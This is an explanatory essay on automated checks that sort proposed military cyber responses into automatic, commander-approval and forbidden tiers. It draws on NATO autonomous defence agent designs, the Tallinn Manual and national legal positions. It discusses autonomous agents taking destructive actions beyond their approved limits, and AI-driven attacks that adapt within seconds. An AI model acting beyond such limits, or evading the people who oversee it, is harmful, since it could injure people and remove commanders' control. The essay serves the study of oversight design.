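# Automated checks on proposed cyber responses: red lines, default rules of engagement and the commander's decision on physical effects

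## How the scheme works and why it separates physical from cyber effects

When someone attacks a computer network, the people who run it can block the address the attack comes from, disconnect an infected machine, shut down a service, or disable someone else's machine over the internet. These are all cyber responses. Software can now propose them and carry them out faster than a person can read the proposal.

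One design for using that speed safely puts an automated check, called the assessor, between the proposal and the act. The assessor forecasts what a proposed response would do. If the response might injure a person, damage an object or cross a limit that people set in advance, it does not run automatically. Usually a military commander then decides whether to run it, though there are a few limits that even the commander cannot override. If the forecast effects stay within data, software and network connections, the response can run at once under orders that commanders have already approved.

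*Cyber C2* (Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) takes the prefix "cyber" to mean little more than "involving a computer", because the field has no settled definition. These Australian defence scientists hold that three properties set cyberspace apart from land or sea. It has so many interacting parts that nobody can comprehend its whole state, a few changed bits can disable a system, and information moves through it extremely fast. The speed is a reason to automate responses, but the other two properties are reasons to expect that forecasts of a response's effects will sometimes be wrong.

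### From detecting an attack to answering it

Intrusion detection means searching network traffic, event logs and the behaviour of machines for signs of a break-in. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), the report of a NATO workshop, described two methods: software can compare what it observes with signatures, the known marks of earlier attacks, or look for unusual behaviour. Signatures were by far the more common method, for performance reasons, but they produce false alarms and depend on prior knowledge of the attack. Any response that relies on detection is subject to these faults. Cutting off a laptop on a false alarm may disrupt its user's work for a morning, and other responses do more harm.

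Intrusion response is the action taken after an intrusion is detected. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, called most existing tools watchers. They raise alerts, and some drop suspicious packets or quarantine a file, but they leave human analysts to plan a longer response. Kott's proposed agent would be a "doer", able to stop processes, reinstall software, end connections and destroy hostile code on its own.

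In an armed force, whoever acts also needs authority. Rules of engagement are the orders that set out when, against what and how far a force may act. A commander is the officer who applies them and answers for the result. Jody Prescott of West Point's Center for the Rule of Law discussed this responsibility in a paper for *2013 5th International Conference on Cyber Conflict*, the proceedings of a meeting that NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE) held in Tallinn. Prescott wrote that the law of armed conflict is likely to apply when a cyber operation injures people or damages objects, and that a commander whose action or inaction leads to violations can bear criminal responsibility.

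### Five proposals on one base

Suppose that attackers have broken into the network of a military base, and that the base's defence software proposes five responses:

- (a) block an outside internet address that keeps sending commands to infected machines;
- (b) cut an infected laptop off from the network;
- (c) restart the controller that cools the medicine store in the base clinic;
- (d) delete the attackers' malware from a server that they rent in a third country;
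- (e) open a circuit breaker that feeds the building where the attackers work.

Each of these responses is carried out by sending a short burst of messages over a network, but their effects differ a great deal. Responses (c) and (e) act on operational technology, meaning computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and ventilation. Opening the breaker has a physical purpose, since it cuts the power to a building with people in it. A technician would call restarting the cooling controller maintenance, and it has no physical purpose, but if the controller fails to come back, the store warms up and the medicine spoils. Such equipment can be reached over a network. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* reports that attackers have struck exposed refrigeration controllers at roughly 700 French supermarkets. The effects of response (d) probably stay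 within software, but neither the company that owns the server nor the country it stands in has any part in the fight.

### The path of a proposed response

In the laptop example, the software proposes to disconnect the laptop and attaches the evidence of infection. The assessor forecasts the direct effect, which is the lost connection, and the chain of events that might follow, such as the failure of a service that depended on the laptop. It compares this forecast with the red lines, the limits that people fixed before the event. If the chain leads to no injury, death, damage or destruction, the disconnection is a cyber-only action. If it also crosses no red line, and the default rules of engagement list this kind of action, it runs without a new human decision.

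Restarting the cooling controller is different because the forecast links the restart to the compressor, then to the temperature of the store, and finally to spoiled medicine. The assessor flags the proposal so that it cannot run automatically, and the restart waits for a commander, who may release it. Commanders can also veto an action that would otherwise run. Some red lines are ones that nobody may override. For example, if the breaker in (e) also fed an intensive care ward, the orders might forbid opening it at all.

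The scheme sorts every proposal into the automatic, commander or forbidden tier, and the system records what it proposed, what it forecast and who decided. Prescott valued such a log because it establishes who is responsible, namely the last person who authorised the activity. For an automatic action, that may be the officer who accepted the default settings when taking over the watch. Prescott also wanted people to monitor each action until it is complete, in case its effects approach a limit.

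The assessor can flag a harmless response, which wastes time during an attack, or let through a response that crosses a red line, which may kill someone. The second error is called a missed harm. The false flag rate is the share of harmless responses that the assessor flags.

### Attacks that outrun review and harm that stays

Defenders measure an attacker's pace by breakout time, the interval between the first break-in and the move to other machines. The security company CrowdStrike put the average at 1 hour 58 minutes when it introduced the measure in 2018, according to *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026). By 2025 the company's average had fallen to 29 minutes, and the fastest intruder needed 27 seconds, CyberScoop (2026) reported. ReliaQuest, another security company, found an average of 34 minutes and a fastest time of four minutes among its own customers, according to Infosecurity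 Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026). The fastest times differ widely, as might be expected of extremes from different sets of customers, but the averages are close and so are the better guide to what a commander would usually face.

Defenders can need far more than half an hour to decide on a response. In September 2026 attackers used two previously unknown vulnerabilities to get into the ticket system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, and AI agents carried out the steps that followed. According to the same Russian-language article, the institute's team took 19 minutes to detect the intrusion, 19 hours to prepare a first response and nine more hours to contain the attack. The delay came from what people did after detection, but approving rules in advance would not have saved all of that time, since some of the 19 hours presumably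 went on finding out what had happened.

Attackers also adapt. In a campaign against medical organisations in Argentina, an AI agent changed tactics 29 seconds after a block and extracted five password hashes from a central server 17 minutes later. On that evidence, blocking an address as in (a) may give the defenders half a minute before they need another response. A commander who can approve one action quickly may still fall behind a sequence of them. Caton coined the word "ultra-tactical" in *Complexity and Emergence in Ultra-Tactical Cyberspace Operations* for operations like this, which happen beyond human perception and intervention.

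The pace is uneven, though. Ensign InfoSecurity, a security company, tested ten frontier AI models. All ten could break into its test system, but at least half struggled to steal log-in details and move between machines consistently, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* argues that faster response is the wrong goal. It describes an agent that went from searching public code for exposed credentials to extracting cloud secrets in five minutes, and concludes that systems should refuse unauthorised requests where the data resides, before any investigator has identified a threat. That would reduce the number of responses to approve, but it would not help the base once the attackers are inside and the laptop carries their malware.

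Prescott considered several ways to keep a person in every decision. Better intelligence gives earlier warning, but adversaries develop countermeasures. Several commanders working in parallel, each with a dedicated team of advisers, might save minutes. Displays tailored to how each commander thinks might save a little more. Direct links between brain and computer would expose a highly trained officer to attack. Prescott concluded in 2013 that no combination of these could match an automated process, and the breakout figures have since made that conclusion easier to accept.

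The risk of irreversible harm pushes the other way. An administrator can unblock an address or reconnect a laptop in seconds, but nobody can restore spoiled medicine. Prescott noted that effects within cyberspace may be both reversible and quick to end, which is much of the case for treating them more leniently. But deleted data may be gone for good if no copy exists, and some physical effects are trivial. The physical/cyber split therefore only roughly separates permanent from temporary harm, and red lines that protect important data have to cover some of the cases it misses.

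### NATO's autonomous defenders

The most detailed plan for software that would make such proposals comes from IST-152, a NATO research group that began work in 2016. Participants at its October 2017 workshop in Prague asked, among other things, how to ensure that an agent "will not take undesirable destructive actions". The group's main product was a reference architecture, a common outline from which member countries could build compatible agents. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) assumes that malware is already on board a vehicle, ship or drone, that an enemy is jamming its radio, and that no cyber expert is within reach.

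The agent repeatedly gathers data about the machine and itself, compares the data with known patterns, and starts planning when it finds a problem. The planning function proposes one or more plans from a repertoire of responses. Action selection ranks the plans by criteria such as cost, time and risk, removes steps that do not fit the situation, and adds precautions. The execution function carries out the steps in order and monitors whether each one ran and what it changed, so that the agent can adjust the plan. Other functions let the agent collaborate with other agents and learn from experience.

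In one worked example, maintenance equipment infects a parked military vehicle. An agent in the vehicle's management system detects a scan of the internal network and alerts agents in the other systems. The agent in the radio system blocks configuration changes, and the agents then isolate their systems from one another and start recovery. All of these steps are cyber-only actions while the vehicle is parked. But the management system also controls steering, so isolating it while the vehicle is moving at speed could kill the crew. The same command can therefore belong in different tiers at different times, and an assessor needs to know what the vehicle is doing to choose the right one.

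Kott and colleagues let an agent delete or quarantine software only under rules of engagement, and only on the computer where the agent resides. They conceded that the agent might still "break" a friendly computer or destroy important data, and argued that commanders must weigh this risk against the death or destruction the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. On the base, the limit on location would rule out (d) and (e). It would not stop (c) if an agent resided on the cooling controller, because it restricts where the agent acts, regardless of what depends on that computer. The architecture requires the agent to assess the risks of destructive actions, but the same software would then propose the restart and judge its risks, a conflict that a separate assessor removes.

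The workshop had also considered other safeguards for systems with lethal capacity. Kott and colleagues suggested giving a human the final authority, or building the system in two tiers so that the agent has no physical access to the lethal equipment. Physical separation is stronger protection than any forecast because it works even when the forecast is wrong. It suits missiles better than refrigerators, because people don't think of refrigerators as weapons and a base may well want to control them over its network.

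The NATO design also called for remote control, with a human able to observe, direct and modify the agent whenever communications allow. In the jammed vehicle, communications would often be unavailable. A commander tier needs a working link to a commander, which is much easier to guarantee on a base.

### Where the split comes from

Prescott's paper appears to be the first publication from NATO's cyber defence centre to separate physical from cyber effects. It compares the cyber commander's position to three-dimensional chess with different rules on each board. On one board, effects reach the physical world and the law of armed conflict probably applies. On another, effects stay in cyberspace and are no more than an annoyance, such as the deletion of non-critical data, so national rules of engagement apply. On a third board, between these two, the direct effects stay in cyberspace but the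 loss of critical networks has grave indirect consequences outside it.

Prescott therefore argued that automated processes should assess proposed responses conservatively and alert a commander to any that could reasonably be expected to injure people, damage tangible objects, or cross pre-set red lines on damage to data. A commander "at some level" then decides, as they also do when a response comes within a margin of uncertainty of a red line for cyber infrastructure, even if it poses no physical risk. Only the remaining responses may run on default settings based on approved rules. Prescott expected these to be the vast majority of cases but gave no count, and the commanders' workload depends on whether that expectation is correct.

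Prescott drew on a 2010 study by Daryl Caudle, a US naval officer, who surveyed 21 senior officers with experience of cyber operations. The officers considered their rules of engagement largely untested, and thought that separate rules for actions wholly within cyberspace would reduce uncertainty and speed up responses. The checking mechanism came from Ronald Arkin's research on armed robots. Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor" that evaluates each lethal response before it happens, a bar on any action that the program classes as unlawful, and an interface through which a commander grants permission or overrides the machine. These correspond to the scheme's assessor, forbidden tier, and release and veto powers.

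No single doctrine contains the whole scheme, so readers have to assemble it from these parts. Prescott's version is a proposal with no official standing. Ann Väljataga and Rain Liivoja offer a partial explanation in their introduction to NATO CCDCOE's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021): lawyers had discussed cyber operations and autonomous weapons separately. When the US Department of Defense drafted its directive on autonomy in weapons, it deliberately left out cyber capabilities because it lacked time and feared complicating the subject further.

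Kott, one of the architects of the NATO agents, has since argued against human intervention in real time. He compares it to a passenger grabbing the wheel of a self-driving car when a pedestrian steps out, and thinks a person is even less likely to succeed in cyber defence, where events are too short and there is too much information. He thinks people should instead shape the agent beforehand by setting its goals, criteria and constraints. Red lines and default rules of engagement do this, so there is little to dispute about (a) and (b). The disagreement is about responses like (c). A commander can telephone the clinic, whose staff may know whether the store holds only bandages this week or the base's entire supply of insulin. Kott's objection is strongest when the attack leaves no time for that call.

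## Which harms and limits count as red lines

The harms covered by the red lines determine whether restarting the clinic's cooling controller has to wait for a commander's decision. Prescott's wording for physical harms is close to the definition of a cyber attack in the Tallinn Manual, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations. Legal experts wrote the Manual at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre, published it in 2013 and expanded it in 2017. It is not legally binding, but governments often draw on it.

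### What the Tallinn Manual calls an attack

Rule 92 of the 2017 edition defines a cyber attack as an operation reasonably expected to cause injury or death, or damage or destruction to objects. The rule reflects Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so a response can be an attack even if the other side struck first. CCDCOE's online reference page *Attack (international humanitarian law)* explains that the violence may lie entirely in the effects. A few ordinary-looking commands therefore count as an attack if they make a pump burst.

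An attack can be lawful. *International Humanitarian Law and the Conduct of Cyber Hostilities* (Schmitt, 2022) sets out the rules that apply to one. Under the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, a force may aim an attack only at people who are fighting and at military objectives. These are objects that contribute effectively to the enemy's military action and whose loss would bring a definite military advantage. The force must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and may not go ahead if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Governments argue about the definition of an attack because most of these rules don't apply to other operations.

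The words "reasonably expected" mean that a response is judged by the harm people could foresee. A response that was expected to kill is an attack even if it fails through luck, while one that breaks a machine nobody could have known about is not. Israel's published position, reproduced on the Cyber Policy Portal, adds that the harm must have some likelihood of occurring and a close enough causal link to the act. Neither condition has a numerical threshold, so whoever configures an assessor has to choose one. Each added link in a chain of events, such as the one from the controller's restart to spoiled medicine, usually makes the harm less likely, but the harm can still be likely if every link is very likely.

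Governments broadly agree that an assessment should include foreseeable indirect effects. Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United States have all said so, according to CCDCOE. The standard example is an operation against an electricity network that cuts power to a hospital and kills patients in intensive care. Schmitt adds a power cut during a winter storm, when people may die for lack of heating, and an operation against a food supply chain that leads to starvation. An assessor that examined only the target machine would miss these deaths.

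Rule 92 does not restrict who counts as a person, so it covers both enemy soldiers and the cleaners in the building that breaker (e) supplies, although the law protects the cleaners far more strongly. But the Protocol defines an attack as violence against the adversary, so a restart that spoils the base's own insulin is hardly an attack in the legal sense, even if a patient dies. The same is true of isolating the steering system of a friendly vehicle at speed. A red line copied from the law would therefore leave out some of the people the defence software is most likely to hurt. It makes sense for the assessor to keep the list of harms but drop the requirement that they fall on an enemy.

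### When a machine stops or data disappears

A response can leave a server physically intact and useless. Governments disagree about whether that is damage.

Denmark, Israel and Peru count only physical damage when deciding whether a cyber operation is an attack, according to CCDCOE. Israel argues that armed forces have long used electronic and psychological warfare, and states have long imposed economic sanctions, without anyone treating these as attacks subject to the targeting rules. The narrow reading also gives commanders more freedom. In Schmitt's example, a force floods an enemy's civilian broadcaster with traffic until it stops transmitting. Attacking the station would be unlawful because it is a civilian object, but on the narrow reading blocking its transmissions is not an attack.

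Bolivia, Ecuador, France, Germany, Guatemala, Japan and New Zealand accept that disabling a target can be enough for a cyber operation to count as an attack. The French armed forces ministry has published the most detailed test, which counts an operation as an attack if the target no longer provides its service, even temporarily. If the loss is temporary or reversible, the operation counts only if the adversary has to act to restore the system, such as by repairing equipment, replacing a part or reinstalling a network. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treats an operation designed to disable a computer as an attack, whether it uses a bomb or code. It argues that a narrower reading would defeat the purpose of the rules.

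The Tallinn experts were also split. Schmitt, who edited the Manual, reports that they agreed only that a permanent loss of function counts as damage. Bobenrieth and Watts (2024), in *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment*, describe a minority who thought that effects on function alone never amount to an attack, and a majority who disagreed about how severe the loss must be and what repairs it must require. Schmitt wants the definition to include at least significant interference with function. He expects governments to move that way as their societies depend more on computers, though states with strong cyber forces may prefer to keep the law vague. Governments had not settled the question by July 2026. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, still described a restrictive and an expansive interpretation, with national positions on both sides.

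The dispute matters most to the base in (d) and (e). If deleting the malware forces the hosting company to reinstall its server, France would call the deletion an attack and Israel would not. Opening the breaker destroys nothing by itself, and someone can close it again within minutes. Israel would call this an attack only if the power cut could be expected to injure someone or damage equipment. Under the French test, the answer depends on whether closing a breaker counts as restoring the system, which is unclear because France's examples all involve more work.

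The targeting rules protect civilian "objects", and experts disagree about whether data can be one. Israel and most of the Tallinn experts hold that data is not an object, since it is intangible and falls outside the ordinary meaning of the word. On this view, an army may delete civilian records if the deletion has no physical consequences that would make it an attack. The legal scholars Heather Harrison Dinniss and Kubo Mačák have argued that data can be an object. Schmitt sees the logic of protecting an archive on a disk if the law protects the same archive on paper. Norway's military manual partly supports the view that data can be an object. It counts the destruction of civilian data as incidental harm when a force attacks military systems, but it seems to use physical consequences to determine whether there was an attack.

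Both positions cause problems. If data is not an object, an army can disrupt much of civilian life by erasing tax, property or medical records. If data is an object, psychological operations aimed at an enemy population, which have long been part of war, become largely unlawful once they involve altering data. France has tried to avoid the choice by separating content data, such as records, from process data, which makes systems run. It protects content data as an object and judges operations against process data by what happens to the equipment. Schmitt finds this appealing but doubts that it has a legal basis. An assessor could apply the French approach fairly easily, though, because software can usually distinguish programs from files such as invoices. In (d), the malware is process data, while another customer's files on the same server are content data.

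The base cannot wait for governments to agree. Schmitt proposed a stopgap that states could adopt as policy, whatever they think the law says. They would refrain from cyber operations that significantly interfere with "essential civilian functions or services", including operations on the data behind those services. They would also avoid any operation whose concrete harm to civilians is excessive compared with its concrete benefit, even if it does not qualify as an attack. The first rule is easier to automate because people can list essential services in advance, whereas weighing harm against benefit requires judgment in each case.

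### The gap in American doctrine

American military lawyers rely mainly on the Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*. Bobenrieth, an army lawyer, and Watts, a professor at West Point, examined its chapter on cyber operations, which takes up fifteen of the manual's more than 1,200 pages. The department has updated the manual three times since 2015 without changing the chapter in substance. The chapter contains no specific test for when a cyber operation becomes an attack. It refers the reader to a general section, which does not define "attack" either.

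Bobenrieth and Watts drew a partial test from the chapter's discussion of lesser operations. Under this test, an operation with only reversible or temporary effects, such as defacing websites, disrupting services, interfering with communications or spreading propaganda, is not an attack. Forces may even direct such operations at civilians if military necessity requires it. This conflicts with the French position. France would consider it an attack to take a company offline for a day, until its staff reinstall the network, but the United States probably would not. A base that housed both countries' forces would have to follow the stricter view or give its assessor two sets of limits.

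Some rules still apply to operations below the threshold of attack. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid a force to destroy or seize enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it, and the American manual warns against confusing necessity with convenience. Bobenrieth and Watts suggest that necessity may mean no other option would bring a similar advantage. If so, deleting the attackers' files in (d) could be unlawful when blocking an address would have worked, even though the deletion is not an attack. But the manual does not explain whether locking an enemy out of a computer amounts to seizure, or which intangible things count as property.

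Additional Protocol I also requires constant care to spare civilians in military operations. Britain applies this duty even to troop movements, while some lawyers confine it to attacks. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, and its manual barely discusses the duty.

The shortage of guidance has practical consequences. In a November 2017 exercise, a lawyer less than a year out of law school spent three weeks as the only legal adviser to a corps-level operations centre, and the job included cyber operations. Bobenrieth and Watts expect this to become more common in a large war, when headquarters have to disperse to survive. A young lawyer can at least telephone someone or reason by analogy, but an assessor needs the answer written down beforehand. It also cannot rely on the wording of an order, because the US Army's 2023 doctrine on information uses "attack" for jamming and for slowing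 enemy networks.

### Effects in another country

A response that breaks nothing may still violate rules that apply in peacetime as well as in war. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Haataja, 2024) examined these rules for the Australian Army. States may use autonomous defences on their own networks, including to block hostile traffic from abroad, because the effects stay within their own jurisdiction. This reasoning covers the blocked address, the disconnected laptop and the cooling controller. It does not cover deleting malware from a server in a third country, or opening the breaker if the attackers' building is abroad.

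Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority within its territory. France and Iran suggest that any unauthorised entry into their systems violates it. New Zealand does not count every intrusion as a violation. Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule, so in its view a remote operation is unlawful only if it breaks some other rule, such as the ban on force. A growing number of states, including Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland, agree with France that sovereignty is a rule, but they have not agreed how large an effect must be to violate it. Most agree that physical harm or interference with a government's functions is enough. The deletion in (d) might therefore be unlawful from the moment the software logs in, or lawful throughout, depending on which country the server is in.

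A state can violate sovereignty, or the ban on force, without meaning to. If a deletion tool spreads by accident and damages equipment elsewhere, the state that released it is responsible. But intention matters for non-intervention, the rule that states may not coerce one another on matters each may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that coercion means an act designed to force a state's decision. A minority, and the Australian government, would include acts that deprive a state of control over such a matter. An assessor that forecasts effects will not detect a coercive purpose, but the people who approve responses in advance can exclude coercive ones.

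A state that has suffered an unlawful act may sometimes respond with an act that would otherwise be unlawful. Stroppa, in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, asked whether software could meet the conditions for this outside armed conflict. The most relevant option is a countermeasure, such as breaking into a foreign computer to make the responsible state stop its own operation. A countermeasure must:

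- respond to an earlier wrongful act by a state, and target that state;
- aim to end the wrongful act or obtain reparation;
- be proportionate to the injury, and as far as possible reversible;
- stay below the use of force, and respect human rights and humanitarian law;
- follow a demand that the state comply, notice of the countermeasure and an offer to negotiate, unless the case is urgent.

The deletion in (d) would probably fail the check. If the country hosting the server has done nothing wrong, violating its sovereignty cannot be justified as a countermeasure. The deletion would also be irreversible unless someone kept a copy.

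Self-defence permits force only against an "armed attack". Most states reserve this term, which comes from Article 51 of the UN Charter, for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, so the threshold is higher than the Tallinn definition of an attack. The United States instead allows self-defence against any illegal use of force. France, Norway and Singapore have said that a severe operation against critical infrastructure may qualify as an armed attack in some circumstances. The defending state must have no adequate alternative to force, use no more than it needs to end the attack, and act while the attack is under way or soon afterwards. Many states also accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but Stroppa doubts that software could recognise the last moment at which defence is still possible. When Stroppa wrote, no state or international organisation had publicly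 classified a cyber operation as an armed attack. An intrusion into a base's laptops is unlikely to be the first, so in peacetime self-defence offers little support for cutting the power in (e).

Attribution complicates both options. Software can help trace an operation to a particular machine, but attackers can falsify the trail. Legal attribution is harder because it depends on whether a state instructed, directed or controlled the people who carried out the operation, and the evidence may come from human sources outside the network. If the attackers are criminals acting for themselves, no state is responsible, so countermeasures are unavailable. Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and the United States accept self-defence against non-state groups, but the traditional reading of the UN Charter does not allow it.

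Stroppa concluded that software could not meet these conditions, partly because scale, effects and proportionality are qualitative and so cannot be encoded in a program. That argument is weaker now that language models routinely handle qualitative questions. Stroppa's other reason, that the software lacks awareness of the strategic context, is stronger. However well a system reasons, it cannot consider information it has not been given, such as an intelligence report or an agreement two foreign ministers reached that morning.

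Haataja reached a similar position through a thought experiment in which software called Chaos defends state A against operations from state B. When blocking fails, Chaos traces the source and disrupts the computers there. Few states would object to the tracing, which is a form of espionage. Disruption is more likely to violate sovereignty, and significant physical damage would probably be an unlawful use of force. To justify that force as self-defence, Chaos would have to attribute the operation to B, judge that it was an armed attack, rule out peaceful alternatives and choose a proportionate response. Haataja thinks people could program some of these judgments in advance, but that others depend on politics and strategy. In principle, a response that met every condition would be lawful even if software had chosen it.

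Both authors' doubts are about software that makes the legal findings itself. The assessor can instead check only whether an authorised person has recorded who is responsible, what legal basis applies and how long the authorisation lasts, and flag the response if any entry is missing. This would rule out an automatic response abroad in the first seconds of an attack, but the defender could still take many measures at home. Stroppa also allows cautious automation of retorsion, meaning unfriendly acts that break no legal obligation.

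### Seven red flags for state operations

Legal limits are often too vague for the people who plan cyber operations. Sven Herpig tried to give them something more concrete in Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), published in December 2025 by a European think tank. He consulted a working group of 38 practitioners and researchers, conducted 34 interviews and held a two-day workshop. The result was seven "red flags", signs that a state's operation below the level of armed conflict is irresponsible and deserves a firm response:

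1. causing physical harm, injury or death;
2. inflicting widespread psychological harm;
3. intervening in domestic political processes;
4. triggering physical disruption or destruction;
5. prepositioning for civilian disruption, for example by hiding malware in a power company's network;
6. preparing the military battleground, for example by planting malware in air defences;
7. lacking or losing operational control.

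Herpig distinguishes these from the red lines of international law and does not offer them as a definitive checklist. They were written mainly to judge what states do to one another, and the working group paid particular attention to Chinese campaigns. They do not cover harm a base does to itself, such as spoiling its own medicine. But Herpig wants planners to use them before an operation and when deciding on rules of engagement, and some of them would work as tests in an assessor.

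Physical harm and physical destruction (flags 1 and 4) match the harms in the Tallinn definition, and Herpig includes second- and third-order effects. He found no operation publicly and directly linked to injury or death, but he found several cases of physical disruption, including the manipulation of Ukraine's grid that cut power to roughly 225,000 customers. He also explains that a fixed list of dangerous actions is not enough, because a power cut may be manageable in Rome on a mild autumn afternoon but deadly in Kyiv in winter or in Manila during a heatwave. The software would therefore need weather data to assess the breaker in (e).

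Loss of control (flag 7) is the easiest flag to check before acting. An assessor can ask whether someone has reviewed the code, and whether it copies itself to other machines, has a reliable kill switch, or leaves a way in for others. These questions matter for (d) because a deletion tool that left a weakness on the rented server would expose the hosting company's other customers.

The flags for prepositioning and battlefield preparation (5 and 6) would work in part. An assessor can look for lasting access to a water utility or an air defence system, but Herpig admits that it is often impossible to tell whether an intruder wants information or intends disruption later. The psychological and political flags depend heavily on purpose and on how the public reacts, so a list of systems to avoid, such as those that count votes, would be more dependable than trying to predict how much fear an operation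 would cause.

Such lists also have gaps. German law designates only some hospitals as critical infrastructure, so a red line based on that definition would leave out smaller hospitals, where patients could also die. Whoever writes the list should therefore base it on what a place does and who depends on it.

Herpig is more permissive than Haataja about striking first. He thinks it may be permissible to degrade a system that holds malware built to disrupt industrial equipment, or malware that spreads without adequate control, before anyone uses the malware. Haataja points out that a state that finds another state's malware in its own critical systems could delete it, which makes force hard to justify as necessary. The defenders on the base can clean their own machines whatever happens to the rented server, which weakens the case for (d) unless the server is about to be used against someone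 who cannot be warned.

### The limits as questions

The commander may waive some limits by accepting the harm, for example by deciding that stopping an attack justifies letting a shelf of medicine spoil. Other limits come from law or from orders that bind the commander, whose consent cannot make an unlawful act lawful, so these limits need their exceptions written into them. The rule "Never affect a computer abroad without a recorded legal basis" needs no waiver. Without its exception, the rule would eventually block a response that the other government had requested, and people would learn to work around it.

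The table applies this division to the base. Its "nobody" rows assume that the state has adopted Schmitt's policy on essential services and made controllable code a fixed requirement. Blocking the address (a) and disconnecting the laptop (b) cross none of the limits, as long as no important service depends on either connection.

| Limit | Question for the assessor | Who may waive it | Effect on (c), (d) and (e) |
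| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm to people | Could the response injure or kill anyone, directly or through a foreseeable chain of events? | Commander, if the harm would be lawful | Flags (e), and (c) if patients need the medicine |
| Damage to objects | Could it break, spoil or destroy anything tangible? | Commander | Flags (c), and (e) if equipment could fail |
| Loss of function | Would a system outside the base stop working until someone restores it? | Commander, if the state's reading of the law allows it | Flags (e), and (d) if the server needs reinstalling |
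| Lost data | Could it delete the only copy of data that someone needs? | Commander, if the deletion would be lawful | Flags (d) if other customers' files are at risk |
| Civilian targets | Would it be an attack, under the state's reading, on anything not recorded as a military objective? | Nobody | Forbids (e) if the building is civilian and the power cut counts as an attack; (d) depends on the server's status and on the state's reading |
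| Excessive civilian harm | If the forecast includes civilian harm, has an authorised person found that it would not be excessive? | Nobody | Holds (e) until someone has made the finding |
| Essential services | Would it interrupt a hospital or another service on the protected list? | Nobody | Forbids (e) if the breaker also feeds the intensive care ward |
| Foreign territory | Would it change anything on equipment abroad without a recorded legal basis, such as consent? | Nobody | Forbids (d), and (e) if the building is abroad, until a basis is on record |
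| Coercion | Does its recorded purpose include forcing a government's decision? | Nobody | None, if the purpose is only to stop the intrusion |
| Control | Could the code spread beyond its target, or leave access open to others? | Nobody | Forbids (d) if the deletion tool fails this check |

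## Forecasting the physical effects of a response

Most of the questions in that table are about what a response would do in the world, but the proposal that reaches the assessor contains only a network address and a command such as "restart". To find out that the command could spoil medicine, the assessor needs to know what the machine at that address controls and who relies on it.

Armed forces have long used collateral damage estimation to forecast the unintended harm that bombs may do to civilians and their property. Planners look for this harm around the target, based on the target's size and the munition they mean to use. *A Collateral Effects Estimate Process for the Canadian Armed Forces* (Bellemore, 2020) explains why this method does not carry over to cyberspace. For example, an enemy's email server may be in another country, and another friendly operation may be collecting intelligence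 from it. Bellemore wants planners to map the target's connections, hardware and software instead, and to estimate how far an effect would spread, how long it would last, and how severe and likely it would be.

Giorgio Bertoli and Lisa Marvel, whom Bellemore quotes, think people exaggerate the risk. They argue that a cyber weapon's behaviour can be controlled much like a bomb's yield. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, gives each side some support. Its makers tried to limit unintended effects, yet it infected around 100,000 systems, some of them in India, Indonesia and the United States, according to Maathuis (2020), in *Effects Assessment for Targeting Decisions Support in Military Cyber Operations*. It affected performance and availability on those other systems, but the physical damage fell on the Iranian facilities. An assessor should therefore forecast an effect's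 reach separately from its severity.

### From a command to a patient

A dependency graph is a map of what needs what. Its points are machines, equipment, rooms and people, and an arrow between two points means that one relies on the other. For the restart in (c), the assessor could follow the arrows like this:

1. The inventory, a list of every machine with its software, location and purpose, shows that the address belongs to the cooling controller in the clinic.
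2. The controller stops working for two minutes while it restarts.
3. The compressor needs the controller, so it stops as well.
4. The medicine store needs the compressor, but its insulation keeps it cold for four hours.
5. The medicine needs a cold store and spoils if the store stays warm.
6. Patients need the medicine. Whether anyone suffers depends on what is in the store and how soon the base can get more.

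A restart that works is harmless, because two minutes is far less than four hours. The danger is that the controller fails to come back and nobody notices. The chance of spoiled medicine is then a product:

P(spoiled) = P(restart fails) × P(nobody acts in time, if it fails) × P(medicine spoils, if nobody acts)

Suppose that one restart in 50 fails, the staff miss one temperature alarm in 20, and a warm store ruins its contents nine times in ten. The chance that a restart ruins the contents is then 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0009, or about one in 1,100.

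Suppose the controller fetches its target temperature from a file server in the office network every time it starts. The installer set this up years ago and nobody recorded it. The defenders have shut that server down because of the intrusion, so the controller starts, finds no target and leaves the compressor off. The alarm also stays silent, because it compares the store's temperature with the target. The first two factors are now close to 1, and the chance of spoiled medicine is about nine in ten. The forecast's numbers were right for the chain it described, but the result was too low by a factor of a thousand because the chain lacked an arrow from the file server to the controller.

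Links like this one, from an office network to operational technology, are easy to miss. Software can find many dependencies by watching which machines exchange messages, but this controller contacts the server only when it restarts, perhaps once a year, so a month of recorded traffic would probably not show the link. To find it, someone would have to restart the controller as a test or ask the installer. The arrows from the store to the medicine and from the medicine to the patients don't appear in network traffic, so the clinic's staff have to enter them and keep them current.

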